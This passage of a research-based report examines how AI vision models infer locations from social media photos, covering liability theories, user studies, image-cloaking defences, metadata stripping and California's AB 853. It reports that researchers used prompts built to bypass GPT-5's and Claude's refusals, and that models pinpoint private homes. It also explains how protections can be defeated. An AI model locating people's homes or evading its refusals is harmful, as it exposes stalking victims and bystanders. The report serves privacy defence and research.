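Legal scholars have applied this kind of reasoning to AI, with conflicting results. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (2024) concludes that companies providing AI tools are probably not the least-cost avoiders when a user breaks securities law. That conclusion may not carry over to stalking, because an investment firm that misuses an AI tool is probably easier for a regulator to identify and fine than a stalker, and more likely to have the assets to pay.

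*principles for product liability with application to ai*, a LessWrong discussion, includes an argument that distinguishes mistakes from malice. A manufacturer can often guard against mistakes cheaply, because one design change saves every user from having to be constantly careful. Malice is harder to design against, because the user can look for a way around any safeguard. By this reasoning, removing GPS data for everyone is a good way for a platform to fix a common oversight, but a malicious user who is refused an answer can rephrase the question. Refusals could still be worthwhile if many askers are merely curious or impulsive, because they are more likely to give up.

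Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that courts looking for the cheapest cost avoider tend to settle on the most visible person, such as the doctor who used a medical AI system or the driver of an autonomous car. That person often has no control over the risks built into the system. Segal would instead put liability on the "Best Algorithmic Risk Governor", the party best placed to observe, evaluate and manage risk across the whole system. Signs that a party fits this role include control over the training data, the model's design and the means of monitoring it.

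A developer that runs its own model fits this description well. A company that releases open weights fits it only in part, because it chose the data and the design but can't see what people do with their copies. Segal's approach would also protect people who post from being blamed just because they are easy to identify. It helps less with the person who asks the model, because Segal's doctors and drivers didn't want anyone to get hurt, whereas a stalker means harm and may be using a model that works as its developer intended.

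The right division of the duty may change over time. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, used a theoretical model of harm from false AI outputs to ask whether the developer or the operator should be liable. They found that the best rule can change as the technology improves, and that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. These findings are relevant to location exposure because some inferred addresses are wrong.

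Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, favours holding manufacturers liable for avoidable harm from defective AI products, which would encourage them to design safer ones. But Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of being sued may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A company that tests how often its model can find private homes will learn something useful, but it will also create a record that plaintiffs could use against it. A liability rule would work better if it gave developers some credit for investigating risks.

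### Rights, risk and context

The argument so far treats the choice as a question of costs. *A Broader View of the Cathedral* (Calabresi, 2014) describes a revival of theories that see tort law, the law of civil wrongs, as a private matter between two people. In one version the injured person has a right to be compensated, and in the other she has a right to get back at the person who injured her. Under either version, the man who turns up at the woman's door has wronged her, even though she could easily have cropped out the house number.

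A related view assigns duties to whoever creates a risk, especially if they profit from it. The seller of a tool that locates people's homes would then have a stronger duty than a platform that only carried the picture, even if the platform could act more easily. But it is hard to decide where such duties should stop, because the woman's phone, her own post and the street-level imagery that the stranger consulted also contributed to the risk.

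Contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, describes a flow of information by five things: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it is shared. For example, a patient tells a doctor about an illness so that the doctor can treat it. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the information is the same, but the recipient and the terms have changed, and the flow breaks the norms of medicine.

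The woman sent her followers a picture of a haircut. The stranger obtained her address, a different kind of information, on terms she never accepted. According to the theory this can violate her privacy even though anyone could see the picture, and a developer whose model supplies the address takes part in the violation. The theory is better at identifying a bad flow than at choosing who must stop it. Norms about new technology may also be unsettled, and Nissenbaum accepts that a flow can depart from established norms if it serves the values of the setting better, which might cover the rescue team. (English judges had a similar thought about noise. In a case that Coase discusses, they observed that a nuisance in Belgrave Square might not be one among the tanneries of Bermondsey.)

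Calabresi and Melamed consider the distribution of wealth and "other justice reasons" as well as efficiency, and their framework has room for strong rights. Their property rule forbids taking something from its holder without her agreement, while their liability rule allows it if the taker pays a price that a court sets. A liability rule for home addresses would let a company reveal where the woman lives and compensate her afterwards, but compensation would be a poor remedy if she were attacked.

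The two approaches disagree most sharply about refusing to give an answer that every asker can get elsewhere. Under the cost formula, such a refusal is worthless. A rights theorist can reply that a company which gives a stalker an address wrongs the victim, whatever its competitors would have done. That seems right as a judgement of the company, but refusing would not make the victim safer, and the harmless users it turned away would still lose something.

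Rights also don't determine how much a company should spend on preventing harm. Every map and camera makes people slightly easier to find, so a duty to remove all such risk would rule them out. A duty to take reasonable care is more plausible, but deciding what is reasonable again means weighing the burden of precautions against the probability and gravity of harm.

### The victim who could have stayed offline

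The economic test should include what people lose by staying offline. If the woman had posted nothing, the stranger would not have found her from the photo, and she would have spent no money, so a careless use of the test would make her the least-cost avoider. But she would have lost contact with friends and perhaps some work. Matsuoka, a pop singer, could have lost much of her career. Suppose five million people would have to stop posting to prevent the $10 million of harm in the earlier example, and posting is worth $50 a year to each of them. They would give up $250 million.

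Lichtman and Posner make a similar point about traffic. Pedestrians could avoid nearly all danger by staying at home, yet nobody thinks this should free drivers from liability. The law expects pedestrians to take some care when crossing the road. The equivalent for someone posting a photo might be to check the background for a house number.

So in the ordinary case both approaches let her post. They can give different answers if she knows a particular man is looking for her. Say there is a 10% chance he will find her through her photos and do $100,000 worth of harm. Her expected loss is $10,000. If that is more than posting is worth to her, the Hand formula implies that she should stop, and a court that followed it might reduce her compensation if she doesn't.

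A good friend might also tell her to stop. The rights theorist can agree with the advice and still deny that she has a duty to follow it, because otherwise a man could reduce her freedom by becoming more dangerous. The economic test gives the less attractive answer here. Coase quotes a legal textbook's view that anyone who dislikes traffic noise must not live in the heart of a great city, but that noise is a by-product of something useful and isn't aimed at anyone. His argument that harm runs in both directions is persuasive when both activities have value, but few people would count a stalker's disappointment as a harm.

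Staying offline may not protect someone who appears in a friend's photo. To be safe, they would have to avoid other people's cameras, which in most cities means staying indoors.

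## What can people do before they post?

People can keep the coordinates out of a photo file with almost no effort, but it is much harder to stop somebody with a capable model from working out where the photo was taken. In the best test of ordinary users, participants missed about half of what a model could infer from short texts, and nearly three-quarters of their attempts to prevent those inferences failed. Software that alters photos does better, but it takes from about half a minute to several minutes per photo, and its protection may not last.

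### What the usual precautions stop

| Precaution | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off location access for the camera | Reading coordinates from the file | Every clue in the picture |
| Leaving out the location tag, or tagging only the city | Reading the exact place from the post | Every clue in the picture |
| Posting after leaving | Finding the person while they are still there | Homes, workplaces and other regular places |
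| Limiting the audience | Strangers seeing the post | Followers, and copies they pass on |
| Cropping, blurring or covering details | Use of the hidden details | Other clues in the same photo or in other photos |

The first precaution gives the most protection for the least effort, since changing the phone's settings takes a few seconds and applies to every later photo. Posting late is useful at a café or a concert, but it doesn't protect the woman who photographed her haircut on her front step, because she will still live there when she posts.

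Limiting the audience works only if the followers are trustworthy. Ma, Sarsenbayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Raising Awareness of Location Information Vulnerabilities in Social Media Photos using LLMs*, recruited 19 people who regularly posted photos. Nine of them had more than 1,000 followers, which is more than most people could vouch for. Ma and colleagues also cite research showing that users tend to underestimate how many people see their posts.

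Cropping and filters offer some protection even when people use them only to make a picture look better. In one experiment that Ma and colleagues cite, such edits hid up to 19% of the photos that software could otherwise locate. Cropping to hide the location should do better, but the poster has to know what to crop. In an example from Luo and colleagues, o3 worked out that a photo came from Century City in Los Angeles by using a reflection in a self-driving car's sensor, a detail hardly anyone would think to check before posting.

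### Can people tell what a model could infer?

The most direct evidence comes from research on text. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 US adults four short comments each, written in the style of online posts. A model could infer one fact about the writer from each comment, such as their location, age or occupation. The comments were synthetic, so the study exposed no real person.

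Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight attributes. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the participant chose "likely" or "very likely" for the right attribute. Participants were right 48% of the time, compared with the 40% expected from choosing at random among the scale's five options. Only 8% recognised all four inferences, and 14% missed all four. The researchers found no link between participants' scores and how often they used chatbots.

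People did best on location, where about two-thirds saw the risk, and worst on occupation, where only about a fifth did. The location score may overstate their ability, because many participants also thought a comment that revealed the writer's place of birth would reveal the writer's current location. This suggests that some people suspect location whenever a text mentions a place. Recognising that a comment could reveal a location is also easier than knowing which words reveal it.

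In the second part of the study, Wang and colleagues tested that by telling participants which fact a model could infer and asking them to rewrite the comment so that the model no longer could, while keeping the meaning. They then ran the inference again on the rewritten comments. Only 27.6% of the rewrites worked, even though the participants knew what they had to hide, which people writing real posts usually don't.

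ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple instruction, succeeded with 50% of the comments. Rescriber, a tool that finds personal information in messages, did worse than the participants. It detected something to change in 78% of the comments. Replacing the detail with a placeholder blocked the inference in 24% of those (about 19% of all comments), and using a vaguer term blocked it in 12% (about 9% of all comments). Rescriber's designers built it to remove explicit details such as names, so the result reflects the limits of that approach more than how well they carried it out. In one comment, replacing "my wife" with a placeholder for a name hid that the writer was married, but replacing it with the vaguer "a family member" did not.

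To see why some rewrites worked, the researchers sorted 124 of the participants' attempts by strategy. Some attempts used more than one.

| Strategy | Rewrites that used it | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing or replacing words | 74 | 36% |
| Deleting the revealing detail | 41 | 63% |
| Using a more general term | 24 | 67% |
| Making the statement ambiguous | 14 | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 12 | 58% |

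These success rates are higher than 27.6% because the researchers picked similar numbers of successful and failed rewrites. The rates are useful for comparing strategies, but they don't predict how often each would work in practice. The numbers are also too small to rank the bottom four. Paraphrasing, the most popular choice, clearly did worst, because it usually changed the wording but kept the clue.

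Removing the most obvious clue from a post is often not enough if the others still fit only one place. When ChatGPT rewrote a comment about a ghost in Munich's Residenz palace, it changed the name to "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the model could still infer Munich. One participant prevented this by writing about a "local ghost story spot", changing the monarch to a man and dropping the word "ornate".

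Successful rewrites usually stayed close to the original in meaning, according to an automatic measure of similarity. But people might behave differently with their own posts, taking more care when their safety is at stake or less when no researcher is asking them to look for risks. A pseudonymous writer can reasonably ask a chatbot for help, as long as they remember that it failed half the time and that the company running it receives the original text.

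### Does it help to show people the risk?

Evidence on photos is weaker because it rests mostly on what people say. *VeilLens* (2026) reports a user study of a protection tool of the same name. Participants rated their earlier awareness of such inferences at 4.6 on a seven-point scale. After seeing eight examples, they rated their surprise at the extent of the leakage at 4.75, only a little above the midpoint.

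In a study by Ma and colleagues, 19 iPhone users ran their own photos through an app for two weeks. The participants were aged 19 to 37, 15 of them were women, and all posted at least once a week. The app marked any readable text and asked GPT-4 where each picture was taken. Participants could then blur the revealing parts, crop them out or cover them with stickers, and have the app check the result. If a photo showed a landmark that would be hard to hide, the app advised them to post it only after leaving the area.

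The app analysed 682 photos and flagged 55% of them. Nearly four-fifths of the flagged photos contained readable text, and the rest contained only a recognisable place. To protect the participants, the researchers did not collect the photos or their GPS data, so they could not check how many of the warnings were right.

In interviews afterwards, 14 participants said the app's abilities had surprised them. One had uploaded a photo of a lecture hall with a tiny university emblem in the corner, and the app named the university. Another learned that the phone company's name at the top of a screenshot could reveal which country he was in. Ten said they planned to change how they took and shared photos, for example by pointing the camera away from street names.

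Nobody tracked whether participants changed their behaviour, and Ma and colleagues write that two weeks is unlikely to change it. People have long said that they value privacy and then given it away, which *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* describes as the "privacy paradox". Warnings can also become less effective with repetition. One participant called them useful but said she might become numb to them after too many.

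Three participants said they would feel more comfortable sharing photos with the app's help. This helps if the app is right, but it could leave people more exposed if the app misses something. When GPT-4 finds no location clues in a photo, that result offers little protection against a stranger who uses a model from late 2026.

The study is still useful evidence that people don't want to hide everything. Some participants liked tagging restaurants and trips, and some were happy to reveal a city but not an exact spot. An app that warns about every recognisable place will therefore often warn people about things they meant to share.

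### Blurring clues and adding noise

Even people who know which details are risky may get less protection from hiding them than they expect. When Luo and colleagues blurred the revealing clues by hand, the share of photos that o3 placed within 564 metres of the true location fell from 47% to 7%. GPT-4.1's share fell from 15% to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only from 50% to 25%. Judging by the percentages, the test probably used only about 20 photos, so the exact figures mean little.

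Shi and colleagues tested a similar approach on their 525 outdoor photos, removing clues and filling the gaps with plausible background. With their GeoTrace procedure, the share that GPT-5-mini placed within 1 km fell from 17.0% to 10.9%. The share within 25 km fell only slightly, from 48% to 44%. The edited photos still showed the plants, climate and building style, along with any small clues the software had missed.

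Adding random speckle to the whole picture is even less reliable. Luo and colleagues tested ten strengths of speckle on 50 photos from each of their risk levels. In one photo, a moderate amount made o3 misread the street names "Edgewood" and "Norwood" as "Englewood" and "Dogwood" and pick the wrong place. With more speckle, o3 used other clues instead of the signs and recovered some accuracy. It recognised a distinctive rock formation even at the highest setting, so a poster may ruin a picture with speckle without being any safer.

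### Computed changes to the image

A more precise approach is to calculate which changes would mislead a model. A digital photo is a grid of numbers, and anyone who can inspect a model's parameters can work out how a tiny change to each number would affect its output. Thousands of changes too small for a person to notice can together push the model towards a wrong answer. One version looks for a change δ to a photo x that maximises

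similarity(V(x + δ), L(g))

while keeping the change to each pixel below a fixed limit. V turns a picture into a list of numbers, L does the same for a place, and g is a false location chosen by the defender. After the change, the photo looks the same to people but resembles a picture of g to the model.

Posters can't inspect the parameters of GPT-5 or Gemini, so they have to calculate the change to a photo on a different model and hope that it also misleads the ones a stranger might use. Luo and colleagues tried this with five photos, using MiniGPT-4, an open model, to compute noise meant to trigger a refusal. None of the three commercial models they tested placed any of the altered photos within 564 metres of its true location, but the models still gave addresses for 60–80% of them. The noise also prevented o3 and Gemini from reading a road sign or counting flowerpots. The researchers concluded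 that the noise offers little practical protection. That may be too harsh, since a wrong address does not expose the poster, but five photos are too few to tell.

In *GeoShield*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025) designed computed noise specifically to counter location inference. They noted that earlier methods often did poorly when images were high-resolution, as phone photos now are by default, or when the changes had to be small.

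*Hiding in Plain Sight*, published in September 2026, describes software that alters a photo's compressed form inside an image generator rather than its individual pixels. The generator is a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into pictures step by step. The software first converts the photo into this compressed form and adds some noise. As the generator rebuilds the picture, GeoCLIP, a separate model that matches photos to coordinates, measures how closely each intermediate version matches a false location. The software adjusts the next step to make the match closer. It also penalises rough textures and shifted edges so that the result still looks like the original.

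The table gives results for DoxBench photos that show both a private home and a person. The researchers used prompts designed to bypass refusals by GPT-5 and Claude.

| Model | Within 1 km, before → after | Within 25 km, before → after | Within 200 km, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19% → 2% | 59% → 33% | 89% → 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19% → 2% | 57% → 36% | 80% → 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18% → 3% | 61% → 46% | 99% → 86% |

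This protects an address well, because a stranger would rarely get even the neighbourhood. But they could often still learn which part of California to look in.

The researchers also tried three false locations on a smaller set of photos that were especially easy to locate. GPT-5's mean error rose from about 20 km to between 113 km and 206 km, and its share of guesses within 1 km fell from 20% to between 0% and 3%. With the false location that produced the 206 km mean, the median error was only 32 km, so a few very distant guesses account for much of that increase.

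Photos that showed homes but no people were harder to protect. GPT-5's median error on them rose only from 8 km to 15 km, although the share of its guesses within 1 km fell from 21% to 4%. Three expert raters rated the altered photos that included people above 4.85 out of 5 for naturalness, but the method can damage small text.

### Recompression, cleaning and several models at once

Platforms shrink and compress most photos before strangers see them, which might destroy a carefully computed change. To test this, the researchers resized protected photos to 1,080 pixels and saved them as JPEGs at slightly reduced quality. They concluded that the protection survived and even grew a little stronger, because the mean error increased. But the share of protected photos that Claude Opus 4.5 placed within 1 km rose from zero to 10%, and GPT-5's share rose from zero to 3%. Those shares matter more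 than the mean to someone worried about a stranger coming to their door. They were still below the 23% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 20% for GPT-5 on unprotected photos compressed the same way.

A stranger can also try to remove the protection from a photo. DiffPure, a published method for removing computed noise, cut GPT-5's mean error on protected photos from 194 km to 50 km. After the same treatment, Claude placed 13% of protected photos within 1 km, compared with 20% of unprotected ones. So a stranger who suspects that a photo is protected, and knows how to remove the protection, can recover much of the lost accuracy with some models.

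Asking several models is easier because it takes no special skill. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 combine the answers of five models, it placed 17% of unprotected photos and 10% of protected ones within 1 km of their true location. The protection worked better when GPT-5.4 combined GPT-5's guesses about three photos from one post. The share within 1 km was then 33% for unprotected photos and zero for protected ones. In that test, either all the photos in a post were protected or none were, and a single unprotected photo of the same place could still reveal the location.

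### Replacing clues with false ones

Software can change what the picture shows instead of disguising the clues. The leading example in *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a photo in which a small floor sign in Khmer script places the scene in Cambodia. Clues like this are often easy to alter without changing the photo's main subject.

Shi and colleagues' GeoShift edits a photo to suggest a false location in three stages. A model lists the features that would be hard to change, such as terrain, climate and building density. It then picks a different place with the same features. Finally, an image editor changes small details, about three per photo on average, to fit the false place. GPT-5-mini placed only 2.5% of the resulting photos within 1 km of the true location and 9% within 25 km, compared with 10.9% and 44% when clues were removed instead.

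False clues work better than removing real ones because the clues that remain after a removal still point to the right place, while a plausible false sign can point the model elsewhere. Someone trying to find the location can respond by asking for several candidate locations or telling the model to ignore clues that don't fit. Shi and colleagues found that this restored some accuracy, though GeoShift still prevented most precise guesses.

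Wu and colleagues' system edits a photo, checks whether a model can still locate it, and repeats the process if necessary. It might change the text on a number plate or swap a post box for one from a neighbouring country, and it can add computed noise if the edits aren't enough. Across 11 combinations of models and search methods, it cut the share of correctly named cities from 41% to 10%. It also worked against GeoSeer, a commercial location tool, whose share fell from 31% to 6%. (A separate system with the same name, described in *GeoCloak* (2026), tries removing, replacing and adding clues and keeps the version that moves a test model's guess furthest.)

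These edits have drawbacks that accuracy scores don't measure. The edited photo shows a street that does not exist, which may not matter for a selfie but would make a family record or a news photo misleading. If the false clues point to a real street, the people who live there take on some of the risk. A poster who uses a commercial editing model has to send it the original photo. Wu and colleagues' system also needs the true location, but it can run on open models on the poster's own equipment.

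### The price, and the models still to come

| Method | Time per photo | Cost per photo |
|---|---|---|
| *Hiding in Plain Sight* | 122 seconds on a high-end graphics card | Not priced |
| GeoShift | 36 seconds | about 6 cents |
| Wu and colleagues' GeoCloak | 8.3 minutes (median) | 32 cents (median) |

Treating an account's 500 photos one at a time would take about 17 hours with the diffusion method, 5 hours with GeoShift and 69 hours with GeoCloak, which would also cost around $160. For most people, the chance of a stalker is so small that the burden would outweigh the expected harm under the Hand formula. For someone who knows that a particular man is looking for her, treating photos could be well worthwhile, at least for new ones that show her home or neighbourhood. She would give up much less than if she stopped posting.

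A person who posts something can't be sure how long its protection will last. Unlike a developer, who can update a safeguard, the poster can't change a copy that a stranger has already saved. The stranger can keep that copy for years and try each new model on it, and needs only one of them to succeed.

Tests of GeoShield suggest how quickly this can become a problem. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Claude Opus 4.5 came within 1 km of the true location for 17% of the GeoShield-protected photos of homes with people, compared with 19% of the originals. Wu and colleagues found that GeoShield still had some effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which named the correct city for 33% of protected photos, down from 51%. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped further, from 48% to 26%. Both groups of researchers were promoting rival methods, and differences between models may reflect their design as well as their age. Even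 so, a poster who relied on GeoShield when it appeared in 2025 would have had little protection against some later models.

Replacing clues should protect a photo for longer than adding noise, because no future model can read a sign that has been removed, though it can still get better at using the clues that remain. Wu and colleagues checked their edits against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The edits also worked fairly well against the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, which named the right city for 14% of the edited photos. But this test covered only one newer model, and a photo may stay online for decades.

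### Old posts, friends' posts and bystanders

People have to use all these methods before anyone else has the photo. Deleting an old post stops new people from finding it on the account but doesn't remove copies others have saved. People may also not want to hide a location until after they have posted. Ma and colleagues cite research showing that someone who normally has no concerns about a location may suddenly want to stay anonymous there. For example, a woman who has shared pictures of her street for years may be stalked only after a relationship ends, when the stalker already has the pictures on his phone.

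She also has little control over what her friends publish. *More than Meets the Eye* (2025) cites an estimate that people share 14 billion images a day on social networks and messaging apps, many of them showing friends and family. If a friend tags her in a photo and adds the location, nobody has to infer where she was. Ma and colleagues also describe "shadow profiles", in which information about people who have deleted their accounts keeps accumulating from what others share.

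Friends can at least agree to ask each other before posting. A bystander in the background usually doesn't know the photo exists, so she can't blur it, delay posting it or object to it. Even a careful photographer who runs the picture through GeoShift is probably trying to hide their own location, and may not know that somebody is looking for the bystander.

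## What can platforms prevent by removing metadata, and by what else?

A platform can delete the coordinates from every photo it publishes so that strangers can't read them. This protects even bystanders who don't know the photo exists. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were already doing this by about 2016. But a house number or a porch is still visible in the picture, and the measures that might deal with those clues are costly, unpopular or easy to ignore. A platform can most easily prevent the inferences its own AI makes.

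### What a photo file holds

A photo file contains the compressed picture and separate blocks of information about it. The most common block is EXIF, which a phone or camera fills in automatically. *LLMs on support of privacy and security of mobile apps* (Nguyen, Carminati and Ferrari, 2025) lists sensitive items that EXIF can hold, including the date and time, the GPS coordinates, and the device's make, model and serial number. None of this shows in the picture, so people rarely notice it.

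In 2012 the magazine Vice published a portrait of John McAfee, the antivirus entrepreneur, while he was on the run. The file still contained the coordinates of where it was taken, and police used them to catch him in Guatemala, according to Kaspersky's *Do your online photos respect your privacy?*. McAfee was the subject of the photo, so changing the settings on his own phone would not have helped him.

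The metadata can also include a thumbnail, a tiny copy of the picture. Editing software should replace it when someone crops the photo. Kaspersky, which sells security software, tried seven programs and found that one, Corel Photo-Paint X8, kept the old thumbnail. If someone used it to crop out a street sign and then published the photo, the sign could still have been in the thumbnail.

Platforms can remove metadata on purpose, but some have removed it by accident when resizing pictures. Most sites show a smaller copy of what the user uploaded, which software makes by decoding the file into pixels, shrinking the picture and compressing the result into a new file. The new file won't have any metadata unless the software copies it across. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a consortium of news agencies and media companies, tested 15 social media sites in 2016 and found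 that metadata sometimes survived in a download at the original size but disappeared from a resized one. This protection is fragile, because a site that starts offering full-size downloads could expose coordinates that resizing used to remove.

Deliberately removing location metadata by default is more dependable than leaving the job to users, and it takes much less effort. If 100 million people each needed 30 seconds to find and change the setting on their phones, they would spend more than 800,000 hours in total, while the platform has to write the rule only once. People who never learned that the coordinates existed would also still publish them. Users lose little under the default, since anyone who wants to share a place can still add a tag.

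### Which services remove it?

The best public tests are old. The most recent comparison of platforms by an established body appears to be IPTC's from spring 2019. Newer lists online contradict one another, and many are anonymous.

IPTC uploaded a reference image with a test value in every metadata field, then checked the image's metadata after upload. Facebook had removed everything except a few authorship and copyright fields, and had filled in two fields with its own values. Kaspersky posted photos to a range of services and inspected them with a browser plug-in. Its article is undated, but the references place it around 2016.

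| Service | Metadata in the copy that others receive | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Removed, apart from some credit and copyright fields in 2019 | Kaspersky, around 2016; IPTC, 2019 |
| Instagram, Twitter, VK | Removed | Kaspersky, around 2016 |
| eBay, Craigslist | Removed | Kaspersky, around 2016 |
| Flickr, Tumblr, Google Photos | Kept, usually with a setting to hide it | Kaspersky, around 2016 |
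| Email, Google Drive, Dropbox | Kept, because the file doesn't change | Kaspersky, around 2016 |

Any of these services may have changed its practice since. The kind of service is probably a better guide than its name. A service that displays pictures tends to make new files, while one that delivers files leaves them unchanged. A photo sent by email, or as a document in a messaging app, usually arrives with its original metadata. A personal website may publish files exactly as its owner uploads them, and a seller on a small marketplace can't assume that it follows eBay's practice. The surest check is to post a photo, download it from another account and look at the file's properties.

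Nguyen and colleagues also report a 2024 test of 5,000 popular Android apps. Testers spent about three minutes on each app, sharing photos while a proxy recorded the traffic leaving the phone. They found that 1,095 apps sent out at least one kind of sensitive metadata and 680, including Microsoft's OneDrive, sent GPS coordinates. The companies received these coordinates, though other users may not have been able to read them, since a company can still remove the metadata on its server before showing the file to anyone.

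### The coordinates that slip through

The best evidence of what ends up on the open web is an audit of CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that AI researchers use for training. The collection is a table of links to the images, which each user downloads with a script. Its curators took the links from web snapshots from 2014 to 2022.

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) report in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that they downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection in April 2025. About a fifth of the links failed. Roughly 102,000 of the images they retrieved had a GPS field in their EXIF data.

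That number overstates the exposure. The download tool had garbled the field, so the researchers extracted it again from 5,000 of the images, and only 28.6% of those had a precise latitude and longitude. If that share holds for all 102,000, about 29,000 images had precise coordinates, or 3 in every 1,000 images successfully downloaded. Around 6% of the images with precise coordinates also had somebody's full name in the metadata.

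Three in a thousand is a low rate, but if the sample is typical, the whole collection links to about 29 million images with exact coordinates. Many of them probably show hotels, landscapes or things for sale. The audit doesn't break them down by subject or website, so we can't tell from it how many reveal someone's home. It does show that the coordinates were still there in 2025, years after the largest platforms had begun removing them from their own pages, which protects people only on those platforms.

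### The copy that the platform keeps

Facebook removes the coordinates from the public copy of a photo but keeps them. Kaspersky confirmed this with Facebook's backup feature. The archive contained the uploaded photos and a page listing their geotags and the IP addresses the user had uploaded them from.

The public copy is what matters for the woman who photographed her haircut, because a stranger can't open Facebook's database. A protester has more to fear from the stored copy if the government can demand the platform's records.

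A platform could avoid this by having its app delete the coordinates before uploading the photo. Most of the apps that Nguyen and colleagues tested sent no coordinates, though some may not have handled photos. If a user wants to tag a place, the app can ask for the location then. The platform would lose data useful for advertising, which may be why platforms started by deleting coordinates from the public copy.

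### Provenance labels and California's AB 853

Removing all metadata also removes information that people use. Photographers rely on metadata for credit and copyright, and IPTC recommends that platforms keep all embedded values, which taken literally would include the coordinates. Provenance labels, which record which camera or AI system produced an image and how someone edited it so that viewers can recognise a fake, are also often stored as metadata.

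From January 1, 2027, California will forbid large platforms from knowingly stripping "system provenance data" or digital signatures that follow a widely adopted standard, to the extent that keeping them is technically feasible. *Assembly Bill No. 853* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to social media, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass messaging services that had more than two million unique monthly users during the past year. The California Governor's Office (2025) announced its signing on October 13, 2025.

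System provenance data identifies the type of device or service that made the content, or relates to its authenticity, and can't reasonably be linked to a particular user. The act separately defines "personal provenance data" as provenance data that contains personal information or could be traced to someone's device. The ban doesn't mention personal provenance data, so a platform may delete the coordinates of someone's home from a picture while keeping the record that an AI system generated it, but the act doesn't require the platform to delete the coordinates.

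Facebook's behaviour suggests that such selective removal is practical. It removed every EXIF field in IPTC's 2016 test, but by 2019 it was keeping the creator's name and the copyright notice and removing the rest. Keeping only a short list of approved fields is safer than deleting forbidden ones, because a place name can appear in a field that nobody thought to forbid. Even approved fields can identify someone, however. In CommonPool, many artist and camera-owner fields contained full names.

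Signatures are harder to deal with. Software computes a digital signature from the information it covers, so any later change to that information invalidates the signature. If a camera signs the coordinates along with everything else, a platform can't delete them without breaking a signature that the act requires it to preserve. The phrase "technically feasible" might excuse the platform, but no court has decided this because the duty hasn't begun. Camera makers could prevent the problem by leaving the coordinates out of the signed record, or by signing a separate fingerprint of each field so that a platform can delete one and viewers can still check the others.

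The act also covers phones and cameras that manufacturers first produce for sale in California from 2028. These devices must embed a record in each photo by default and let users choose a record that names the maker and device and gives the time and date. The act doesn't list location among these details, but a series of photos with exact times can still show that someone visits the same café every Tuesday morning.

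A platform that loses labels only because its software resizes photos may not be stripping them "knowingly", but it could hardly claim that after testing the software. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The wording may also change under Senate Bill 1000, a pending rewrite described in TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. A second proposal, California State Assembly's *AB 2713* (2026), would let platforms offer the provenance data as a separate download, which could make it easier to leave out the personal part.

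### How much is stripping worth against a model?

Removing metadata does not hide a street sign in the photo, as Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models*. It still matters, because coordinates from a phone usually lead to the right building, while the best model in the DoxBench test came within about half a kilometre for only one photo in five.

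If 1,000 strangers each had one photo with its coordinates intact, nearly all of them could find where it was taken. Without the coordinates, around 200 would get within half a kilometre and fewer would find the address, so removing the coordinates would stop about 800. The benefit is smaller against someone who has a whole account to search, and it will shrink as models improve, but few safeguards achieve this much for so little money.

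### Warnings and narrower audiences

Liu and colleagues want platforms to go further and filter out images that could reveal a location. In their example, a customer posts a photo of a coffee shop with a journalist meeting a whistleblower in the background. The platform handles that photo before the public sees it.

Filtering, however, would block far too many photos. Ma and colleagues' app flagged 55% of the photos it checked from its 19 users, and no platform will block half of what people post. A platform could show a warning instead, but someone who posts 200 photos a year would see 110 warnings at that rate and would soon stop reading them.

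A platform could choose its warnings better than a separate app can, because it knows whether the post is public. If the upload includes coordinates, the platform can also compare them with the places where the user usually posts, and recognise a photo taken at home without guessing from the picture. It could then warn only about public photos from home that show a house number, and delete the coordinates afterwards. This idea is untested, and it would not help the whistleblower, because the customer who took that photo isn't at home and doesn't know that anyone in it needs protection.

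Showing new posts only to friends unless the user chooses otherwise would do more. A stranger who never sees the photo can't give it to a model, and the default also covers people who never think about their settings. Anyone who needs an audience, as the singer Ena Matsuoka did, could switch to public posting, so users wouldn't lose much. Platforms would lose more, because they make money when strangers look at each other's posts.

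The same default could apply to old posts, which might be restricted to friends after a year. Hardly anyone reads a three-year-old birthday message, but it is still useful to someone trying to find the family.

### Limits on bulk copying

Scraping is the automated copying of large numbers of pages. A website can ask scrapers to stay away by publishing a file called robots.txt, but scrapers can ignore it. The tool that downloads CommonPool ignores this file but respects a similar tag on individual images, so a site owner who has already refused scraping in robots.txt would also have to tag every image.

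Refusing to send the image file works better than removing its metadata. Of the 2.7 million links that failed in Hong and colleagues' download, 19% failed because the server denied permission. Some of those images still opened when the researchers visited the links by hand, so the site had probably recognised the scraper and blocked it. But the block came late. CommonPool's curators had already fetched the same images in 2023, and by the time of the audit people had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller subsets 2.2 million times.

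A scraper may also find a second copy elsewhere. Hong and colleagues traced one image, a military document showing a Social Security number, to a social media account in the name of the person the document described. The copy in CommonPool came from a different image host, and deleting the social media post would not have removed the image from that host.

None of this hinders a stranger who saves one photo by hand. Limits on scraping matter more for specialised location tools. In Jiang and colleagues' test, one such tool, GeoRanker, placed about half as many photos within a kilometre of where they were taken when it had no other pictures by the same photographer to match. Platforms can deprive these tools of their easiest matches by keeping users' albums out of the tools' image collections, but general-purpose models don't need those collections.

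### Altering the picture at upload

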